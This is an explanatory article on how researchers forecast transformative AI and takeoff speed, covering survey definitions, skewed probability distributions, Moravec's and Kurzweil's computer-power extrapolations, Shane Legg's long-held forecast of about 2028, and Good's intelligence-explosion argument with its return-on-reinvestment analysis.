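# How AI researchers forecast the arrival of transformative AI, and how their forecasts spread

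## Timelines, takeoff and the ways of making a forecast

AI forecasting tries to predict when machines will reach a stated level of ability, usually near or above that of people, and how quickly they will improve afterwards. The practice is about as old as the field. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of dated predictions, starts with Alan Turing in 1950 and includes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 remark that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Computer scientists, philosophers, foundations and professional forecasters have since used various methods to predict dates, and a handful of written arguments have become reference points that later forecasters adopt or dispute.

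The forecast dates remain far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in April and May expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century at all. Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence that came out between the two may explain part of the gap, but the two groups were also answering different questions.

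### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can. This definition is too vague to judge whether a forecast was right, so forecasters use more precise definitions, which differ. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues require AGI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they forecast the automated AI researcher separately.

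Surveys of researchers mostly use another term, HLMI, which stands for "human-level machine intelligence" in some questionnaires and "high-level machine intelligence" in others. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, this includes physical tasks such as plumbing as well as intellectual ones such as proving theorems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a less demanding definition, requiring that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older definition, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, is looser still and requires only that machines can carry out most human professions as well as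 a typical human.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "transformative AI" for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a historically important technology would probably qualify, as would systems that could do most of the world's full-time jobs at roughly human cost. Because the definition concerns a system's effects, a system might be transformative while lacking many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later reported that most newcomers take the term to mean something far smaller, because the definition sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The foundation expected that developments in AI might have made the transition more or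 less inevitable by its forecast date, but not that the whole transition would be visible by then.

A single survey shows how far a definition can move a forecast date. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI and 774 about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Yet an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. One possibility they raise is that respondents pictured machines actually taking over the jobs, although they had told respondents in both questions to judge feasibility, not adoption. The two are easy to confuse. For example,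 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment.

The same review distinguishes the year a capability first exists, the year it is in wide use, and the year its effects on society become measurable. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster, but a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may still both be right, if the first means the year the capability exists and the second means the year its effects can be measured.

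### A timeline is a probability distribution

Serious forecasters spread their expectations over many years, so a timeline is best given as a probability for each year, or equivalently as a curve showing the chance that the milestone will have arrived by that year. To build such curves, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for only three pairs of a year and a probability (for example, the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%). They fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves.

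These distributions are usually skewed. A milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today, but it could take a century or more, so the curve rises steeply and has a long tail of late years. The mode, median and mean therefore differ, though they would coincide if the curve were symmetrical, and a forecaster could defensibly report any of the three. For example, if a forecast made in 2020 has a waiting time that follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 15 years, the mode, the single most likely year, is 2035. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2045. The mean, the average of all the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2050 because the long tail makes it later.

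Journalists have confused the most likely year in a forecast with the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a month-by-month scenario around the year they thought most likely, the mode. Their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and those of some co-authors were as late as the early 2030s. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new dates based on medians, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names the Guardian and the Independent among them.

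"Median" can be confusing in surveys because it often has a second meaning there, the middle respondent's answer. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2016, quotes a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists each gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. The median answer was 2050, but a few very distant answers raised the mean to 2072.

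Conditions matter too. The 2050 of the Forecasting Research Institute assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. Multiply the two and the chance by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%; the unconditional median would fall somewhere in the later 2050s. (The multiplication is rough, because the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

### Takeoff: speed and continuity

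Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Its speed is how long the transition takes, which could be weeks, years or decades. Takeoff is continuous if progress keeps to its earlier trend, and discontinuous if it leaps ahead of that trend. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a discontinuity as a system that delivers the equivalent of many years of prior progress at once. For example, if a score has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

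People often confuse fast takeoff with discontinuous takeoff, but either can occur without the other. An ability that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months, which is very fast but still continuous. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress, followed by decades of ordinary improvement, would be discontinuous but slow. If progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker systems what is coming, though they may have little time to act on the warning if progress is also fast. After a discontinuity, the developer may be years ahead of every rival, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that market pressure and liability law would then do little to encourage safety. A more recent paper from Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the evidence for approximate continuity as relatively robust. It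 identifies the most compelling counterargument as the possibility that crossing some threshold, for instance in the coherence of a system's reasoning, might unlock many abilities at once.

Where takeoff begins depends on the definitions above. Muehlhauser points out that by the time machines match people at the last occupation, they will probably be vastly superhuman at most others. If takeoff is measured from a strict definition of HLMI, much of the move from human-level to superhuman ability may therefore happen before the starting point.

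### Four ways of forecasting before 2020

The oldest quantitative method extrapolates computer power. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs (B) and how many an affordable computer performs now (C), then assumes that C doubles every d years. The computer matches the brain after d × log₂(B/C) years. With a doubling time of eighteen months, a thousandfold error in B shifts the date by about fifteen years, and Muehlhauser found estimates of B that differed by many orders of magnitude. The formula also leaves out software, which most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected to be the harder part.

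Reasoning about self-improvement starts from the idea that if AI systems can do AI research, better systems will find further improvements sooner, and progress may accelerate. Whether it accelerates or slows depends on whether researchers, human or artificial, become more capable faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. This reasoning is much more relevant to takeoff than to timelines, because someone can accept that AI will take weeks to move beyond human level and have no opinion about the century in which that will begin.

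Surveying experts has the advantage that they know the technology. But Karnofsky had major reservations about the surveys available in 2016, chiefly that respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts that anyone could investigate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) had underestimated it even more.

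Forecasts from historical base rates use how often comparable things have happened and ignore how AI works. Karnofsky counted two transitions of the relevant size in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and used this only to argue that a third would not be unprecedented. Anyone who wanted a probability from this count would have to choose a window. The chance of another transition in the next twenty years is about 0.4% at a rate of two in 10,000 years, but nearly 7% at a rate of one in 300. History can also be used to estimate how often technology advances in sudden leaps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* notes that the researchers largely chose cases that looked likely to be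 discontinuous, so such leaps are presumably rarer in technology at large.

Forecasters take the inside view when they reason from a model of how something works, and the outside view when they reason from the record of similar cases. Self-improvement arguments rely almost entirely on the inside view, and base rates almost entirely on the outside view. Extrapolations of computer power combine the two, since they join a historical trend to a theory about what the brain's computing power implies. Experts answering a questionnaire may use either view.

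### How a text can change a reader's date

A text can give the reader an argument, in the form of a premise or piece of evidence that they had not considered and that leads to a different date. It can give a number, which the reader takes as a starting point and adjusts, perhaps not very far. Or it can show what respected people believe, and the reader defers to them, moving towards their view without checking the reasoning.

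A forecast can influence readers through its argument, its number or its author's reputation, and the effects differ. If readers were persuaded by the argument, refuting its premise should move their dates back, and readers with different assumptions should arrive at different dates. A published number can influence even readers who reject its derivation, so estimates cluster around it. Deference depends on who wrote the forecast and should disappear when readers don't know the author. The difference matters when counting opinions, because ten people who have each tested an argument provide more evidence than ten who took their date from the same colleague.

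Early signs suggest that people's forecasts did not always depend on arguments. Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people in conversation to change part of their reasoning, such as how much weight to give past failed predictions, but their overall date rarely shifted. Their dates apparently didn't depend on the reasons they gave. He also noticed that expert surveys agreed closely with extrapolations of computer power, but suspected that the experts already knew the published extrapolations and had been influenced by their dates. He hadn't measured this, but if he was right, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project records a case of deference, or something close to it, from one of its own members. Eli Lifland recalls moving his date from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

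One document can affect forecasts in all these ways at once. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked this through their models and brought their dates forward. Their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by that November. They were responding to evidence, and they showed their steps. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that many others were reconsidering their timelines in the same weeks. A reader could have arrived at the same year merely by hearing that well-informed people now said 2027.

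### Machine learning researchers and the AI safety community

Machine learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data. Surveys generally identify them by where they publish. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey team wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading 2015 conferences, and 352 replied. There is no comparable list for the AI safety community. It consisted of people who worked or wrote on the risk of advanced AI escaping human control, many of them connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a few funders and some online forums.

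Before 2020 the overlap seems to have been small but influential. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10%, basing this estimate more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers than on surveys. The three were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. All were friends Karnofsky had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Karnofsky acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

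Researchers who specialised in AGI were another small group, distinct from mainstream machine learning, and they were heavily represented in early surveys. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), observed that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 came from the list of most-cited AI authors. The published predictions of individuals came from a similarly narrow set of people. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the predictions in the main collection came from the earliest AI scientists, people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, or a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s.

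## Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolation of computer power, and Shane Legg's forecast of 2028

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early extrapolation of computer power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated how much computing the brain does and how fast computers were getting cheaper, and concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of argument in a popular book, with a firm date of 2029. Shane Legg, who read Kurzweil and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has kept to a date in the second half of the 2020s for more than twenty years.

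### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The calculation then runs as follows:

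- A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
- Ten images a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the shakiest. Moravec compared the volume of the brain, 1,500 cubic centimetres, with that of a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Comparing neuron counts would have given a much lower answer, a ratio of only 1,000, since by his figures the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million. Moravec explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Either way, the method assumes that the rest of the brain does about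 as much useful computing for its size as the retina does, and that programmers can imitate it as efficiently as they imitate edge detection.

The result allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate neurons individually. He instead had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

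Moravec offered one check on his estimate for the brain, a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The two figures agree if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well with an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

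Moravec estimated a date by extending the price trend. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that personal computers delivered a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they had to improve about a millionfold, or twenty doublings. Those doublings would end in 2017 if each took a year, in 2027 if each took eighteen months, and in 2037 if each took two years. Moravec thought the doubling time had fallen from two years after World War II to eighteen months in the 1980s and about one year by the late 1990s, so his forecast of the 2020s allowed for some slowing.

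Moravec's date was for the arrival of cheap hardware, because he assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do the work of one person. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century at the current rate, or by about 2050.

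Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, and his 2004 account records how they changed.

| Period | Basis for the brain estimate | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | 10¹² | A million linked chips, within about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
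| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between the second estimate and the third, Moravec raised the computing power he required tenfold and cut the machine's price to a tenth, so the target became a hundred times more computing per dollar. The date hardly moved, because new data showed prices falling faster than he had assumed. These two large corrections happened to cancel, so the stability of the date is little evidence that the inputs were reliable.

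Moravec's colleagues thought his first estimate was far too pessimistic. AI researchers were working with computers of about 1 MIPS, a millionth of what he thought they needed. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used a similar price curve and added a theory of why it would continue. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* states the theory as a law that each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil applied this to both biology and technology. In computing, he put the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and one year by 1999.

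The theory mattered because Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by about 2020. He thought computer power would keep growing as before, because chips were only the latest technology behind that growth and three-dimensional circuits, carbon nanotubes or optical computing could replace them. Showing that transistors could not shrink much further would therefore not have refuted him.

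Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was also much higher than Moravec's. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he put it at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Computers would need seven or eight more doublings to reach it. Yet in the 1999 book he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2019, slightly earlier than Moravec's cheap machines, so he was assuming very rapid growth. He also predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations a second in 2009, which implies a 20,000-fold improvement over the next ten years. For the decade after that he predicted only a thousandfold improvement, which is odd if growth is accelerating. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's next book on the subject, lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ but still postponed the date to around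 2023.

Kurzweil allowed ten more years for software, which gives his famous date of 2029. In the 1999 book he predicted that by then machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely accept the claim. In the Scientific American article he expected researchers to have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by the same year, mainly by scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods. He has since described 2029 as the year computers pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation.

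In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil recalled that his prediction had alarmed people at Stanford, who held an international conference about it. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he reported that far fewer people doubted the hardware forecast than when his earlier book came out. The remaining dispute was about whether anyone would have the software.

### Whether software follows hardware

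Both forecasts assume that researchers will soon find the right programs once computers are fast enough, an assumption that a price curve cannot establish. Moravec supported it with the history of his own field. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the ones that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because their budgets fell as fast as prices did, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Throughout both periods, sponsors of computer chess paid for the biggest machines, and the programs improved steadily.

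The chess comparison is the strongest part of Moravec's argument, because it shows what happened in a branch of AI that had enough computing power. But faster computers improve chess programs unusually directly, by letting them search further ahead, and other abilities may not work that way. Moravec's history makes a good case that weak computers held AI back, but we can't tell from it how long researchers will need once computers are powerful enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a version of this objection against Moravec in 2021.

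On hardware, Moravec did well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second by the company's specification, which is very close to his 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's figure for 2019 was more than 200 times higher than that. (The units are not quite the same, and graphics cards do less precise arithmetic several times faster, but this does not close the gap.)

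Moravec had partly foreseen how the software would arrive. A home computer with his 10¹⁴ instructions a second was not enough by itself to produce a humanlike robot, and the most capable systems came out of data centres. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg compared a data centre, which he supposed used 200 megawatts, with the brain, which uses 20 watts. Moravec had ruled out tying up an expensive machine in one person's job, but a data centre avoids this if the program it trains can be copied. He had also suggested that supercomputers at a factory might train a program once and copy it into vast numbers of cheaper robots.

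In the same interview, Legg said AI systems were far better than people at languages and general knowledge, but still weak at learning new skills over time and at some kinds of visual reasoning. He expected some of the remedies to need new algorithms as well as larger models and more data. He also thought plumbers' jobs would be safe for a while. That fits Moravec's picture, which put hand-eye coordination on the peaks, although machines learned to converse well before they could do a plumber's work. Abundant computing does seem to have led to the software, but unevenly and after a delay that could not have been predicted from the price of computing.

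Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, objected to forecasting AI by extrapolating exponential trends. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), he pointed out that such trends stop when they meet a physical limit or when customers no longer want more. The memory of a $400 iPod, Apple's music player, doubled repeatedly until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more annual doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but nobody needed to carry that much music. Brooks also denied that AI itself was improving exponentially. The recent success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took decades, and no law determines when the next such breakthrough will come.

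Moravec and Kurzweil had answered the first point long before. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had given detailed reasons for thinking chips were near their limits. Chip progress then sped up, because the industry had money to spend and laboratories already had solutions. Kurzweil argued more generally that an evolutionary process improves its own means of improvement and that the resources it needs are "essentially without limit", but this argument would apply equally well to the iPod. Moravec's reply is better because it gives a mechanism and a case in which the sceptics were wrong.

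Neither reply addresses Brooks's point about breakthroughs. To answer it, a forecaster needs a reason to think that more computing power would lead people to better algorithms, and Legg had one.

### What Legg took from Kurzweil

Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and by the end of 2009 he was working among neuroscientists at University College London. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he first formed the views behind his forecast around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was convinced by its claims that computing power and the world's stock of data would both keep growing exponentially for decades.

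The rest of the argument was apparently Legg's own. If computing and data are both growing exponentially, an algorithm that can use more of them becomes steadily more valuable, so people have a growing incentive to look for one. Finding one makes computing and data more valuable too, which attracts further investment. Legg then asked when it would become possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He extrapolated the trends to the 2020s and expected big things to start happening then.

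Legg's argument is better than either of the extrapolations it grew out of, because it doesn't need an estimate of the brain's operations per second and it gives a reason to expect software progress to follow hardware progress. The success of large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, fits it well. The argument also suggests that Legg took premises from a book and worked out his own conclusion, rather than copying the date.

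The first of two reasons for caution about the story is its chronology. Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009) that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and a year later he dated the prediction to 1999. If he didn't read Kurzweil until about 2001, the book may have confirmed a date he already had. He may equally have misremembered by a year or two.

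The second is that Legg gave different reasons in 2009. He never mentions the growth of data in the post. He argues that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 (they did so in 2022), so computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and the main question was algorithms. He relied on neuroscience to answer it. He thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was much harder to understand, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something able to fill its role within ten years. His date stayed the same from 1999 to 2023 while his argument for it changed. Muehlhauser noticed in conversation that other people also changed their reasoning but kept their overall forecast.

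Readers of the post challenged Legg's confidence. Carl Shulman, who also worked on forecasting AI, commented that most people with comparable knowledge would probably not give similar dates, and that Legg needed to explain why they disagreed. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing together. Those he had asked had roughly similar estimates, he said, though he admitted that they were quite likely a biased selection. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, wrote that his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year. These people may have each reached the same answer from the same trends, or they may have been reading the same books and one another's work.

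Other researchers have used the curve without deriving a date from it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Patel raised the essay with Legg because it claims that search and learning are the two methods that scale. Sutton's conclusion about which research to pursue supports the premise that software follows hardware, but a reader can accept it and still expect AGI in 2030 or 2080.

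### What the 2009 forecast said

Legg's 2009 forecast was unusually precise for its time, with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028, and 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. On the last day of 2011, he restated it as a log-normal distribution with the same mode and mean, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The median of a log-normal distribution always lies between its mode and its mean, so his was between 2025 and 2028.

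The median can be calculated from the mode and mean Legg gave, which are 15 and 18 years after the end of 2009. A log-normal with parameters μ and σ has mode e^(μ − σ²), median e^μ and mean e^(μ + σ²/2). The mean divided by the mode is therefore e^(1.5σ²), and setting this equal to 18/15 gives σ² ≈ 0.12. The median is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), or about 17 years, which falls at the start of 2027. As a check, the shortest interval that holds 90% of this curve runs from 2018 to 2037, almost exactly the range in the post.

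The original forecast gave a 50% chance by about the start of 2027, and between 57% and 63% by some point in 2028. Legg was already giving a slightly later forecast, 50% by 2028, in 2011, when he answered a set of questions that Alexander Kruel was sending to AI researchers. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The log-normal distribution he restated that December reaches 90% in 2036, fourteen years sooner. Legg may not have seen these as different forecasts. Most people who quote a distribution remember one or two numbers from it, and 2028 was the mean in the first forecast and the median in the second.

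Kruel also asked about takeoff. Legg thought the team of humans who understood a human-level system was more likely to scale it up to something significantly superhuman than the machine was to do so itself. After that, he thought, the machine would probably begin to improve itself. He wrote that this "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. It was reasonable for Legg to have a narrow range of dates for human-level AI but almost no view on the speed of what followed, because trends in computing and data are much better evidence for the date than for the speed.

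When Legg restated his forecast in 2011, he added a shorter-term prediction that others could check. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had separate learned systems for each of these abilities, but apparently nobody had combined them. The nearest match came in 2022, when DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but did not process sound. Legg's prediction was about three years early, a reasonably small error for a forecast made in 2011. His own company built Gato, however, so the model is only partly independent evidence of his foresight.

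### Whether the target moved

A forecaster who keeps the same median year as time passes without AGI has changed the forecast, because ruling out the early years of the original distribution moves its median later. Someone who held Legg's 2009 log-normal distribution, and had learned nothing since except that AGI had not arrived, would have had a median of early 2029 by October 2023. Legg told Patel that month that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which was still close to his original distribution.

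By December 2025 the same calculation gives a median in the second half of 2030, and only about a 35% chance by the end of 2028. That month Legg guessed on Google DeepMind's podcast that "minimal AGI" was probably about two years away, though it might be one or five. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his odds as 50% by 2028. Because he had kept the same date, he was now more optimistic than his old curve implies. Recent progress could justify that, and so could "minimal AGI" being an easier target than the one he first forecast.

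In 2009 Legg forecast "roughly human level AGI", which he didn't define in the post. In 2023 he told Patel that AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. His 2025 definition of "minimal AGI" is nearly the same, so the word "minimal" did not make it less demanding. It distinguished this kind of AGI from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. The Decoder reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The 2009 phrase could refer to either kind, so his forecast date has either stayed the same or moved to the early 2030s, depending on how the phrase is read.

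To pass Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system must first match typical human performance on a large collection of cognitive tasks. A team with full access to its workings then spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find even one, the system fails, but it only has to perform as well as an ordinary person. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median forecast was 2050, were asked about a much higher bar, the 90th-percentile professional. That difference accounts for some of the twenty-two years between their date and Legg's.

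## The intelligence explosion argument and the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate of 2008

Shane Legg gave a narrow range of dates for human-level AI but had almost no view on how fast machines would improve afterwards. The best-known argument that they would improve very fast comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea for several weeks on the blog they shared. Both expected growth far faster than anything in history, but they disagreed, mainly about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

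### Good's argument and what Vinge added

Good's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including a better version of itself.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier, because designing ability rises faster than the remaining improvements get harder. **(This premise carries the weight.)**
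5. Machines therefore improve faster and faster, and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state the fourth premise, and went from the third step to the conclusion with the word "unquestionably". Without that premise, each machine could improve on the last by a smaller margin, so that intelligence approaches a ceiling. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

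Good came closest to defending the premise when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

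The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't affect premise 4, which concerns what happens once such a machine exists.

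Vinge also widened the argument. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, but so might large networks together with their users, people closely connected to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved. Whichever came first would speed up progress, including progress towards even more intelligent beings, "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would bring an equally large change. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

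The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show that each speed-up would lead to another. Vinge wrote that if people could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start. The speed of individual processors stopped following its old trend in 2004, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so the general levelling-off he described did not happen.

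### Returns just above and just below one

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recasts premise 4 as a question about the size of a number, k. In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if it is above one. For AI, k is the return on reinvested cognitive work, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by applying its latest improvement to AI research.

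Suppose a system gains 10 points of ability, uses them to improve itself, and each later gain is k times the one before.

| k | First four gains | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 99.5 | just under 100 |
| 1.0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 159 | about 11,600 | about 1.4 million |

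The total never passes 100 if k is 0.9, but it grows without limit if k is 1.1. After ten rounds, though, the second total is only about two and a half times the first, so someone watching the early rounds might not be able to tell which process they were seeing.

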